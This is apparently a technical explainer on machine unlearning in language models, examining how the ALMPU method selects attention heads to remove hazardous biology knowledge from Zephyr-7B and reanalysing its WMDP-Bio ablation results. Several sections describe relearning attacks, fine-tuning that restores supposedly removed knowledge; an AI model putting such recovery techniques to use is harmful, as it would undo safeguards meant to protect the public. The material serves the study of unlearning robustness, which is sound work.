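# Selecting attention heads for unlearning: sensitivity scores compared with random, full and layer-restricted choices

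## What unlearning changes in a model, and how success is measured

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps its other abilities. Much of the interest in it comes from privacy law. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) cite rules such as the European right to erasure, which lets people ask a company to delete their personal data. A language model has no record to delete, only billions of weights adjusted by training, and retraining it without the data costs too much to do on request. Researchers have since applied unlearning to hazardous knowledge too, such as how to make a virus more dangerous, which developers want to remove before releasing a model to the public.

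Some unlearning methods first search for the parts of the network that handle the unwanted knowledge. *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, by Tian and Zhou (AAAI 2026), presents one such method, ALMPU (Adaptive Localized Memory Perturbation Unlearning). ALMPU scores a model's attention heads, small parallel units inside each layer, for sensitivity to hazardous text and intervenes only on the heads with the highest scores. Judging whether this choice works better than a random one requires knowing what unlearning does to a model and what the usual measurements can detect.

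### The forget set and the retain set

An unlearning method works from two collections of text. The forget set represents the knowledge that should go, and the retain set represents the behaviour that should stay the same. Ren and colleagues define the goal through an ideal model, one trained from the start on everything except the forget set. If $p^*$ is the distribution of that model's outputs, unlearning looks for a model whose own distribution $p_u$ makes the distance $D(p_u, p^*)$ as small as possible. Nobody has the ideal model, because training it is the very expense that unlearning exists to avoid. Methods therefore usually minimise a substitute, a sum of two losses:

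$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

$\alpha$ sets the weight on retention relative to forgetting. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset et al., 2026) also requires that the forgetting extend to paraphrases of the forget set and that the procedure take less compute than retraining.

The two losses conflict wherever harmful and harmless knowledge overlap, as Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) found with biology in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Their forget set consisted of PubMed papers on dangerous topics. They had also compiled a retain set of general biology papers, but they used Wikitext, a corpus of Wikipedia articles, because their method worked better when the retain set did not resemble the forget set. After unlearning, the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, and its score on the college biology part fell from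 68.1% to 63.2%. But the method also removed ordinary virology along with the hazardous kind, and the score on the virology part fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give.

### Layers, heads and the residual stream

Zephyr-7B, the model used in most of these experiments, is a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, according to Hugging Face's *Model Card for Zephyr 7B β*. The configuration file of a model derived from Zephyr-7B, Hugging Face's *zephyr-beta-math / config.json*, lists 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, or 1,024 heads in total.

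The model carries a vector of 4,096 numbers from layer to layer for each input token. This vector is called the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice, first from its attention heads and then from its MLP, a feed-forward block.

An attention head moves information between token positions. It computes a query vector for the current token, and a key vector and a value vector for that token and each earlier one. The match between the query and each key gives a set of weights, and the head's output is the weighted average of the values:

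$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

In Zephyr-7B, each head's output is a vector of 128 numbers. The layer joins the 32 heads' vectors end to end and multiplies the result by the output projection matrix, which gives the 4,096 numbers that go into the residual stream. Each head has its own slice of this matrix, so the attention block's contribution is the sum of 32 contributions, one from each head. ALMPU intervenes on a head's output vector just before the projection, while the heads are still separate.

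The heads are not fully separate earlier in the computation. Mistral-7B uses grouped-query attention to run faster (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023, *Mistral 7B*). In the configuration above, 8 sets of keys and values serve 32 sets of queries, so four heads share each set. Changing one set of key weights would therefore alter all four heads that share it, while changing an output vector alters only one head.

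The MLP processes each token position separately. It expands the 4,096 numbers to 14,336, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result back to 4,096. Its matrices hold about four-fifths of a layer's weights. Many researchers think the MLPs store a transformer's facts and the heads carry those facts to the positions where they are used. If they are right, a method that searches only the heads for hazardous knowledge leaves out the part of the model most likely to store it.

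### RMU, gradient ascent and NPO

ALMPU builds on RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Li and colleagues introduced along with their benchmark. RMU leaves the model's answers out of its loss altogether and acts on the residual stream at one chosen layer $\ell$. Write $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ for the stream at token $t$ in the model under training, and $M_{\text{frozen}}(t)$ for the same quantity in an untouched copy. The two losses are

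$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\!\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f} \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert_2^2\right]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r}\!\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r} \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $x_f$ and $x_r$ are texts from the forget and retain sets, and $L_f$ and $L_r$ are their lengths in tokens. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ is a random direction held fixed during training, and $c$ sets how far along $\mathbf{u}$ the activations should go. Training drives the stream at layer $\ell$ towards one large meaningless vector on forget texts and holds it where it was on retain texts.

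The direction of that vector hardly matters. An earlier version of the method steered activations towards those of a "novice" in the subject. When the team analysed that method, they found that its effect came from making the activations larger, and that a random direction worked just as well. They suggest that later layers have trouble processing such large activations.

For Zephyr-7B the usual choice is layer 7. Li and colleagues chose it by searching from the third layer to the last, and Tian and Zhou object that no theory guides a choice based on results alone. RMU in this form updates only the MLPs in layers 5, 6 and 7, on the grounds that MLPs encode knowledge. It changes no attention head's weights and no weights after layer 7, so the later layers keep whatever they store about biology but can no longer use the input they receive.

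Two other methods are common baselines. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to lower the probability that the model gives to the forget texts. Its loss has no lower bound, and it often severely damages the model's general abilities. NPO (Negative Preference Optimization) lowers that probability relative to the original model's, and its updates weaken as the gap between the two grows. Ren and colleagues credit this weakening with preserving much more of the model's usefulness.

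### WMDP-Bio and the unlearning effect

The standard test of whether a model has lost hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. Li and colleagues had experts write its 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 form the biosecurity part, WMDP-Bio. The topics include viral vectors, reverse genetics and the history of bioweapons. To avoid publishing dangerous instructions, the experts asked about precursors to the most dangerous information and closely related material, not that information itself. To check this indirect approach, Li and colleagues compared WMDP-Bio with 122 more sensitive questions that they had held back. Zephyr-7B's scores on the two sets were similar to each other both before and after unlearning.

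Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. The model's answer is whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it rates most probable. Zephyr-7B scored 63.7% before unlearning and 31.2% after RMU. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses this benchmark to test a new method on Zephyr-7B, with Wikitext as the retain set and RMU as a baseline.

Tian and Zhou turn the score upside down and report an unlearning effect, or UE:

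$$\text{UE} = 100\% - \text{accuracy}$$

Their formula for UE uses accuracy "on $D_{\text{forget}}$", the forget set, but that set is running text with no questions. The accuracy must be that on WMDP-Bio. This is consistent with the reported UE of 35.4% for the untouched model, which corresponds to 64.6% accuracy, close to the 63.7% in the original benchmark paper.

An untouched Zephyr-7B already has a UE of 35.4%, and a model that guesses has about 75%, so the useful range is some 40 points wide and UE can't be read as the percentage of knowledge removed. A UE of 70% means that the model is near chance, not that 30% of the knowledge is left. A value well above 75% would be a warning sign, because a model can only do worse than guessing if it still has some way to tell which answer is right. With 1,273 questions, sampling noise gives a single accuracy figure a standard error of about 1.3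 points, before counting variation between training runs, so gaps of a point or two between methods deserve little trust unless they recur.

UE also doesn't measure whether a model keeps its other abilities. A model reduced to gibberish would score 75%, the same as a model that had lost only its hazardous biology knowledge. Only a separate measure such as MMLU can distinguish them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice questions can also miss dangers that would appear only in longer, more realistic tasks.

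### Why researchers try to bring the knowledge back

A model may score low on WMDP-Bio after unlearning either because the knowledge has left its weights or because the knowledge is still there but something keeps it from reaching the output. Ren and colleagues call the first removal and the second suppression, and they classify methods by which one the designers intended. They count gradient ascent and NPO as removal methods and RMU as a suppression method.

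Examining a model's activations does not settle whether unlearning has removed knowledge or only hidden it. Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from a model's activations, on models treated with RMU. At every layer the probes did only slightly better than chance, which the team took as a sign that RMU does more than hide the knowledge superficially. But they also wrote that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it alters only three layers. They therefore ran a relearning test, fine-tuning an unlearned model to see whether the knowledge would return, using the cybersecurity half of their material. They chose Mistral-7B because it was easier to fine-tune than Zephyr-7B. The model's performance on the cybersecurity questions came back.

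The amount of text needed shows whether fine-tuning on the forget set, as in that experiment, recovers knowledge still in the model or teaches it again. When Tian and Zhou fine-tuned on texts from the biosecurity forget set, the UE of RMU, which is meant to suppress knowledge, fell from 70.9% to 51.6% after 10 texts and to 37.6% after 15, close to the untouched model's 35.4%. Gradient ascent, which is meant to remove knowledge, had the highest initial UE, 72.1%, but fell to 39.2% after 10 texts. Ten or fifteen papers cannot contain the answers to 1,273 questions on such varied topics, so most of what returned must have been in the weights all along.

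Fine-tuning on unrelated text is a cleaner test because the text supplies almost none of the missing knowledge. When Tian and Zhou fine-tuned on Wikitext, NPO's UE fell from 70.0% to 58.2% after 10 samples and 39.8% after 500. RMU's UE was still 68.5% after 500. RMU's apparently strong resistance may be due to the choice of text, because its retain loss usually keeps activations on Wikitext close to their original values, so further training on Wikitext may change the weights little.

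A relearning test can therefore show that knowledge was still present, but passing it does not prove that the knowledge is gone, because each test tries only one attack, with one kind of data and one set of training choices. Tian and Zhou note that RMU resisted relearning for longer in their test than in earlier work by Łucki and colleagues, who fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions instead of raw papers.

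### Two claims about selected heads

The case for choosing heads by sensitivity combines two claims that need separate evidence. The concentration claim, about the model, is that a small number of heads do most of the processing of harmful knowledge. Tian and Zhou write this as an inequality in which some small set of heads $H^*$ has much larger total outputs on harmful text than all the other heads combined. Large outputs alone would not be enough to establish the claim, since a head may produce large outputs on every kind of text. The targeting claim, about the method, is that unlearning works better when it intervenes on those heads than elsewhere. Tian and Zhou treat their ablation results, in which they swap the selected heads for other choices, as support for both claims.

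Even if the concentration claim is true, targeting might bring no advantage. RMU can corrupt the residual stream at layer 7 for every downstream component, wherever the knowledge is stored, and a model might also bypass a few altered heads. Boglioni and colleagues cite two earlier studies, Hase and colleagues (2023) and Lee and colleagues (2025), in which the success of an edit or of unlearning did not depend on changing the parameters that a localisation technique had identified.

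Intervening on the selected heads might also give better results even if the knowledge is spread across the whole network. The selected heads may lie in layers where any intervention works well, or intervening on fewer heads may interfere less with the rest of the unlearning.

Testing the targeting claim requires a random control, in which the same intervention is applied to the same number of randomly chosen heads, preferably from the same layers. Testing the concentration claim requires evidence of where the knowledge is located that doesn't come from the scores. Boglioni and colleagues point out that the test is otherwise circular, because checking one method of locating knowledge against another shows only that the two agree, and both may be wrong.

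## How a sensitivity score picks attention heads

ALMPU takes its method of choosing heads from LoFiT (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024), which fine-tunes a language model on a new task by changing only a few of its heads. LoFiT trains a temporary set of multipliers on the heads' outputs, chooses the heads whose multipliers moved furthest from 1, and discards the multipliers. It then learns a vector to add to the output of each chosen head. Tian and Zhou copied the selection almost unchanged, but they trained the multipliers on hazardous text, whereas LoFiT used up to 500 examples of a task.

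### Training the scaling factors

Selection starts by freezing all the model's weights. Tian and Zhou then give head $i$ in layer $l$ a vector of scaling factors $A^l_i$, with one number for each element of the head's output $z$, and replace the output at every token by

$$z \leftarrow (1 + A^l_i) \odot z$$

where $\odot$ multiplies element by element. A factor of 0 leaves an element as it was, 0.5 makes it half as large again, and −1 deletes it. Across all of Zephyr-7B's heads, that makes 131,072 factors to train. They start as small random numbers around zero, and training adjusts them to lower

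$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{selection}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \sum_{l,i} \lVert A^l_i \rVert_1$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy on the forget set, the usual training loss of a language model. It falls as the model gives a higher probability to the word that comes next. The other term is an L1 penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values of all the factors. A factor therefore moves away from zero only if this lowers the cross-entropy by more than $\lambda$ per unit. After training, each head's score is the length of its vector, $S(l,i) = \lVert A^l_i \rVert_2$, and ALMPU keeps the $K$ heads with the highest scores.

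Selection trains the model to predict hazardous papers better, which is the opposite of unlearning. Yin and colleagues interpret a high score modestly, as a sign that the head needs a stronger intervention for the model to learn the task. Tian and Zhou take it to mean that the head is more important for processing harmful knowledge. Their claim is about how the model worked before the factors were trained, and the score alone is not enough to support it.

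### What the score measures

Write $g$ for the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to a head's output, so that $g_j$ is the rate at which the loss rises as element $j$ grows. Changing the factor $A_j$ changes that element by $A_j z_j$, so by the chain rule the loss changes at the rate $z_j g_j$. One step of plain gradient descent of size $\eta$, starting from $A = 0$ and ignoring the penalty, gives

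$$A = -\eta\, \mathbb{E}[z \odot g], \qquad S = \eta\, \bigl\lVert \mathbb{E}[z \odot g] \bigr\rVert_2$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the forget texts. After a short training run, then, a head scores high if its output is large and the loss is sensitive to that output.

Researchers have long used the product of output and gradient to measure a head's importance. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, used it to decide which heads they could delete from a translation model and from BERT, an early language model. They multiplied each head's whole output by a single mask variable, 1 to keep the head and 0 to delete it, and scored the head by the sensitivity of the loss to that variable:

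$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl| z^\top g \bigr|$$

To compute $I_h$, Michel and colleagues take the absolute value for each text before averaging. They found this crucial, because otherwise texts with strongly positive and strongly negative contributions cancel out. Such texts can cancel in LoFiT's score, because training averages the gradients before the norm is taken. However, contributions from different elements of the same head can cancel in $I_h$ but not in LoFiT's score. Michel and colleagues also normalised the scores within each layer, whereas LoFiT compares raw norms across the whole model.

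The table shows a worked example with three invented heads, each with two output elements, and a step size of 0.1. In the last two rows, the loss for a change $u_j$ in each output element is $g_j u_j + u_j^2/2$, and training runs until that loss reaches its minimum, again without the penalty.

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output $z$ | (2, 1) | (0.5, 0.25) | (1, 1) |
| Loss gradient $g$ | (−0.3, 0.2) | (−0.3, 0.2) | (−0.4, 0.4) |
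| Product $z \odot g$ | (−0.6, 0.2) | (−0.15, 0.05) | (−0.4, 0.4) |
| Importance $I_h$ | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| $A$ after one step | (0.06, −0.02) | (0.015, −0.005) | (0.04, −0.04) |
| Score after one step | 0.063 | 0.016 | 0.057 |
| $A$ after full training | (0.15, −0.2) | (0.6, −0.8) | (0.4, −0.4) |
| Score after full training | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

After one step, head 1 ranks first, followed by head 3 and head 2. After full training, the order is reversed. The outputs of heads 1 and 2 must change by the same amount, but head 2's output is a quarter as large, so its factors must move four times as far. In this simple model the final factor is $-g_j/z_j$, which grows as the output shrinks. A high score can therefore mean that a head currently contributes very little.

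The L1 penalty partly corrects for this. With $\lambda = 0.15$, both of head 2's factors would stay at zero, and head 3 would rank first. So any of the three heads can rank first, depending on the length of training and the strength of the penalty. Yin and colleagues set $\lambda$ between 0.0005 and 0.005 and trained for three to five passes over the data. Tian and Zhou don't report $\lambda$ or the number of passes.

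The optimiser also matters. Yin and colleagues used AdamW, which divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients. Its first step therefore moves every factor about the same distance, whatever the size of its gradient, so the factors would be nearly equal across heads and would no longer resemble $I_h$. Tian and Zhou's pseudocode shows plain gradient steps, but they do not name the optimiser they used.

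With any optimiser, the score ignores whether a head should be scaled up or down to predict the text better, and it can be zero for a head the model needs. If the model already uses a head at the best possible strength, no rescaling lowers the loss, so the factors stay at their starting values, even though deleting the head might ruin the predictions.

### Scores from deletion, probes and gates

The direct way to test whether a model depends on a head is to remove the head, which is called ablation. Michel and colleagues set one head's output to zero at a time and measured the model's performance. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) uses ablation to find heads on which a model's safe responses to harmful queries depend. Tian and Zhou's diagram also labels ALMPU's selected heads "safety heads", although they don't test whether the model refuses anything when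 selecting them.

Activation patching is a gentler version. The researcher replaces a component's output with its output on a different prompt and measures the change in the model's answer. This takes a separate run for each component, so many researchers estimate the effect from gradients instead, which they call attribution patching. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) writes the true effect of changing an activation $a$ by $\delta$ and its estimate as

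$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat\Delta = \delta^\top \nabla_a M$$

where $M$ is a number read from the model's output, such as the log-probability of a word. Deleting a head means setting $\delta = -z$, so $I_h$ is the average size of the estimated effect of deletion.

The estimate can be poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated with true effects for the connections between components and found a weak relation ($R^2$ = 0.27). One cause is the softmax inside attention. When an attention weight is close to 0 or 1, a small change to the softmax's input barely moves it, so the gradient is tiny even if a large change would flip the weight. *AtP* (2024) found many components that gradients ranked too low for this reason, especially among queries and keys. The errors can also be concentrated in a few components, as in a GPT-2 test reported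 in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), where four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Because ALMPU uses only the top of the list, an estimate that is good on average can still lead it to select the wrong heads.

LoFiT trains its factors over many steps, so they can capture effects that a single gradient misses. However, a trained intervention may show what a component can be made to do rather than what it normally does. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that a learned direction can shift a model's attention in ways that swapping in a whole activation from another prompt does not.

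Probes score heads without changing the model's computation. Inference-Time Intervention, a method that Yin and colleagues used as a baseline, trains a simple classifier on each head's output to predict whether an answer is truthful, and scores the head by the classifier's accuracy. High accuracy shows that the head's output contains this information but, as *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) points out, not that later layers use it.

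The method of Nam and colleagues is the closest to ALMPU's selection. They freeze the model, multiply each head's output by a single gate between 0 and 1, and train the gates to improve next-word prediction on a task. A gate near 1 is ambiguous, because the head may be essential or may make no difference. They therefore train the gates twice, once with a slight push towards 1 and once with a slight push towards 0. A head helps with the task if its gate stays high under both pushes, interferes if its gate stays low under both, and is irrelevant if its gate follows the push. LoFiT's score ignores sign, so it cannot separate helpful heads from interfering ones, and it can miss a helpful head that needs no adjustment.

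Nam and colleagues also repeated the training with ten random seeds for each of four Llama models and three tasks. Overall, 84.0% of heads counted as helpful or interfering in at least one run. On syntax questions, no more than 1.5% of any model's heads counted as helpful in every run, though on mathematics the figure ranged from 18.3% to 38.3%. They conclude that a model contains several overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task. LoFiT's selection appears steadier, since Yin and colleagues got roughly the same heads from two seeds. But if several sets would work, a stable ranking may only mean that the training procedure consistently tends to select one of them. Tian and Zhou show a single ranking and report no repeats.

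### From a high score to harmful knowledge

ALMPU trains its scaling factors only on the forget set, which consists of biology papers. The cross-entropy loss includes every word in those papers, and most of the words are ordinary English, statistical phrasing, citations and non-hazardous biology. A head that helps the model write in the style of a journal article would lower the loss on nearly every sentence, while a head that supplies a rare dangerous fact would lower it on only a few words per paper. The score could therefore favour heads that help with biomedical prose in general.

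The obvious control is to train another set of factors on harmless biology papers and look for heads that score high only on the hazardous ones. Tian and Zhou had the data for this, because their retain set included the benchmark's general biology corpus as well as Wikitext, but they do not report such a comparison.

Other methods do include a control of this kind. WAGLE, which scores individual weights for unlearning, combines the gradient of the forget loss with the gradient of the retain loss, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025). Nam and colleagues have a contrastive version of their gates, which they train to lower the loss on one kind of prompt while raising it on another:

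$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} = \mathcal{L}(\text{retain}) - \mathcal{L}(\text{forget})$$

The tests used word tasks such as forming plurals, presented through either worked examples or a written instruction. One set of gates was trained on five other tasks to forget the instruction format and keep the examples format. On plurals, these gates cut accuracy from 98% to 0% with an instruction, but only from 98% to 92% with examples. The reverse training was less selective. It cut accuracy with examples to 0%, as intended, but also cut accuracy with an instruction from 98% to 21%. Some of the heads that the gates shut off evidently served both formats, and a score computed from the forget data alone would not reveal such overlap.

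It is unclear how much the heads that matter for hazardous biology overlap with those that matter for harmless biology. Michel and colleagues deleted heads one at a time and found that the effects on two datasets from the same task correlated at above 0.5, which suggests that some heads matter for almost any text of a given kind. Yin and colleagues, however, found that LoFiT picked mostly different heads for different tasks, with less than a third in common. But those tasks, which included avoiding popular misconceptions and working out family relationships, are much less alike than a paper on a dangerous virus and a paper on a harmless one.

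Tian and Zhou's formal hypothesis, the inequality about $H^*$, concerns the size of the heads' outputs on harmful text. They could test it by running the forget texts through the model once and recording the outputs, but they report no such measurement. Their heat map shows the norms of the scaling factors, which need not follow the size of the outputs. In the worked example, full training gave the highest score to the head with the smallest output. They cite "knowledge editing research", meaning LoFiT, as evidence for the hypothesis, but LoFiT's experiments test which heads are useful to adjust when a model learns a task.

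### How ALMPU uses the selected heads

After selection, Tian and Zhou discard the scaling factors and give each chosen head a perturbation $\delta_{l,h}$, a vector that they add to the head's output:

$$\tilde h_{l,h} = h_{l,h} + \delta_{l,h}$$

The perturbations start as random noise. Training then alternates between two updates on every batch. The weight update is ordinary RMU. The perturbation update leaves the weights alone and changes the perturbations to lower

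$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{head}} = \lambda_{\text{memory}}\, \text{MSE}\bigl(p_\theta(y|x_f),\, p_{\theta_{\text{ref}}}(y|x_f)\bigr) + \lambda_{\text{reg}} \sum \lVert \delta_{l,h} \rVert_2^2$$

MSE is the mean squared difference between the predictions of the perturbed model and those of the original model, $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, on hazardous text. Lowering it brings the original predictions back, so the perturbations work against the unlearning, much as a relearning attack would, which is why Tian and Zhou call the technique memory preservation. They write in their longer abstract that the perturbation "forces the model to preserve specific knowledge", and that this results in that knowledge being removed more thoroughly.

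The two statements fit together if ALMPU is a form of adversarial training. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes robust unlearning as a min-max problem, which one can write as

$$\min_\theta \Bigl[\, \max_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert \le \rho} \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta + \epsilon) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta) \Bigr]$$

The inner step finds the small change $\epsilon$ to the weights that best undoes the forgetting. The outer step trains the weights so that the forgetting survives that change. *AGTAO* (Li, 2026) uses a similar pair of steps but perturbs the model's activations, which is closer to what ALMPU does with head outputs. Any such scheme has to apply the perturbation while it trains the weights to withstand it.

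Tian and Zhou's description leaves it unclear whether ALMPU's perturbations are present during the weight update. They write that the weight update runs "without involving adversarial perturbations" and that the perturbation update holds the weights fixed. Taken literally, this means the perturbations never affect the weights, which would end up the same as under RMU alone, whichever heads were chosen. But they also attribute the method's robustness to the model having to find representations that remain stable under the perturbations, which requires the perturbations to be present during the weight update. Their pseudocode is compatible with either account. It switches the perturbations on for the perturbation update and has no line that switches them off before the next batch.

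It is also unclear what happens to the perturbations at the end. The pseudocode's header lists the output as an unlearned model "with adversarial perturbations", but its last line returns only the model. If Tian and Zhou kept the perturbations out of the weight update and dropped them at the end, ALMPU would be the same as RMU and could not have resisted relearning better than RMU, but they report that it did. If they kept them out of the weight update but left them in the finished model, that model would contain vectors trained to restore its hazardous answers. The perturbations were most likely active during the weight update, because the explanation of the method requires it.

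RMU computes its loss at layer 7. A vector added to a head in layer 8 or later cannot change what the model computed at layer 7, so it leaves the weight update unchanged. Tian and Zhou report that high scores are concentrated in layers 5 to 9, so some of the heads they selected may have had no effect on training.

Two further details weaken the link between the scores and the finished model. First, ALMPU scores the heads only once, before unlearning begins. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026), a method for deleting heads, recomputes its scores after every deletion, on the grounds that each change shifts the gradients and makes old scores misleading. RMU also changes the model continually, so the heads that were most sensitive at the start may not be the best ones to defend at the end. Second, Tian and Zhou describe a search for robust solutions throughout a ball of radius $\epsilon$, but their algorithm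 contains no such radius. It keeps one perturbation per head at a time and limits its size only through the penalty $\lambda_{\text{reg}}$.

Tian and Zhou do not give the value of $K$ either. Yin and colleagues selected 32 heads (about 3%) or 96 heads (about 10%) in a Llama model with as many heads as Zephyr-7B, and found that accuracy levelled off once they selected 10% to 20%. ALMPU may have used similar numbers, but its definition of the selected set covers the whole model, while a remark in the ablation study places all the selected heads in RMU's layer, which would limit $K$ to 32. The ALMPU paper has no appendix or link to code, and its AAAI page lists no supplement. Anyone repeating the selection would have to guess $K$, $\lambda$, the learning rates and the number of training steps, and without $K$ they could not draw a random set of heads of the same size.

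## Selected heads against random heads, all heads and fixed layers in one unlearning method

To test whether the choice of heads matters, Tian and Zhou ran ALMPU with its perturbations in different places. Each time, they unlearned hazardous biology from Zephyr-7B, fine-tuned the unlearned model on a few texts from the forget set, and measured the unlearning effect (UE) on WMDP-Bio. The original model has a UE of 35.4%, and a model that guesses randomly has a UE of about 75%.

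### ALMPU against other unlearning methods

The complete method, which uses selected heads, resisted this fine-tuning longer than the five methods Tian and Zhou compared it with. One of these, DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), trains the model to prefer a refusal to the hazardous text. Another, GA-MP, is Tian and Zhou's own combination of gradient ascent (GA) with perturbations in every layer. The table gives UE in percent for each number of fine-tuning texts.

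| Texts | RMU | NPO | DPO | GA | GA-MP | ALMPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.9 | 70.0 | 71.5 | 72.1 | 68.4 | 70.1 |
| 5 | 59.2 | 52.5 | 54.2 | 46.5 | 55.3 | 70.9 |
| 10 | 51.6 | 47.0 | 45.5 | 39.2 | 47.0 | 66.7 |
| 15 | 37.6 | 42.5 | 43.8 | 39.1 | 42.8 | 61.4 |
| 20 | 38.2 | 40.0 | 42.0 | 38.3 | 40.5 | 54.6 |
| 30 | 37.9 | 38.5 | 40.5 | 37.5 | 39.9 | 52.7 |
| 40 | 36.5 | 37.2 | 39.2 | 36.5 | 37.8 | 44.5 |
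| 50 | 36.1 | 36.0 | 38.0 | 36.4 | 37.4 | 42.2 |

ALMPU delays relearning but does not prevent it. Its lead over RMU peaks at 23.8 points after 15 texts and shrinks to 6.1 points after 50. By then the model has regained about four-fifths of the accuracy it lost through unlearning.

An independent experiment supports the RMU column, which is the baseline for judging what the perturbations add. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) used the same model, questions and measure, and averaged each result over five random draws of fine-tuning texts. RMU's UE fell from 66% to 39% after fine-tuning on 20 texts and to 37% after 40, close to the 38.2% and 36.5% in the table.

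However, Fan and colleagues measured a UE of 57% for NPO after fine-tuning on 20 texts, while Tian and Zhou measured 40.0%. Different fine-tuning settings may explain the gap. Tian and Zhou don't report their learning rate or the number of passes over the texts, and Fan and colleagues found that two more passes over the same 20 texts cut NPO's UE from 57% to 37%. It is therefore safer to compare results within one paper than across the two.

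### The two ablation tables

The first ablation varies how the heads are chosen. Tian and Zhou note that all heads in this comparison come from the layer RMU uses, so the random rows cover 8, 16 and 24 of that layer's 32 heads, and the full row covers all 32.

| Heads perturbed | 0 texts | 25 texts | 50 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 63.9 | 54.8 | 43.1 |
| Random 75% | 64.3 | 52.2 | 40.3 |
| Random 50% | 67.8 | 48.9 | 40.1 |
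| Random 25% | 69.2 | 45.1 | 38.2 |
| Selected by score | 70.1 | 53.4 | 42.2 |

The second ablation places the perturbations in early, middle or late layers, or in all layers.

| Layers perturbed | 0 texts | 25 texts | 50 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 65.1 | 47.2 | 37.8 |
| Middle | 68.2 | 49.8 | 39.2 |
| Late | 69.4 | 41.5 | 36.4 |
| All | 64.5 | 50.8 | 41.1 |
| Selected by score | 70.1 | 53.4 | 42.2 |

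Tian and Zhou conclude from the first table that their selection gives the best balance, with the highest initial effect and competitive resistance to fine-tuning. They acknowledge that perturbing all heads gives more resistance, and suggest that wider coverage interferes with the initial unlearning. In the second table, the selected heads have the highest figure in every column. They take this to confirm that a few components process most of the harmful knowledge.

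The argument from balance has some merit. In the random rows, adding heads raises the UE after 25 texts from 45.1% to 52.2% but lowers the initial UE from 69.2% to 64.3%. The selected heads avoid this trade-off. Interpolating between the random 75% row and the full row gives an initial UE of about 64% for a set that matches the selected heads after 25 texts, which is about 6 points below the selected heads' initial UE.

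Plain RMU, which uses no perturbations, starts at 70.9%, higher than every row in both tables, so the perturbations do not explain the high initial effect. Before fine-tuning, the advantage of the selected heads is that perturbing them lowers RMU's result very little. Perturbing late layers or a random quarter of one layer's heads lowers it only slightly more.

### Which gaps exceed the sampling error

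A different set of 1,273 equally good questions would have given slightly different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas for this uncertainty. For a score $p$ on $n$ questions marked right or wrong, and for the difference between two models A and B, the standard errors are

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$$

The selected heads' UE after 25 texts is $p = 0.534$, which gives a standard error of 1.40 points for one score and 1.98 points for the difference between two such scores. The usual 95% margin for the difference is 1.96 times that, or 3.9 points. The margin is about 3.6 points for the scores before fine-tuning and 3.8 points for those after 50 texts, so question sampling is unlikely to explain a gap of roughly 4 points or more.

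The next table shows how far the selected heads are ahead of each alternative, in points of UE. A dagger marks a gap larger than its margin.

| Alternative | 0 texts | 25 texts | 50 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 25% | 0.9 | 8.3 † | 4.0 † |
| Random 50% | 2.3 | 4.5 † | 2.1 |
| Random 75% | 5.8 † | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Full, one layer | 6.2 † | −1.4 | −0.9 |
| Early layers | 5.0 † | 6.2 † | 4.4 † |
| Middle layers | 1.9 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
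| Late layers | 0.7 | 11.9 † | 5.8 † |
| All layers | 5.6 † | 2.6 | 1.1 |

Eleven of the 24 gaps exceed the margin, all in favour of the selected heads. Only the early layers trail the selected heads by more than the margin in all three columns, and the middle layers do so in none. After fine-tuning, the test cannot distinguish the selected heads from a random 75% of one layer's heads, all the heads in that layer, or all the heads in the model. The full set's small lead over the selected heads is also within the margin.

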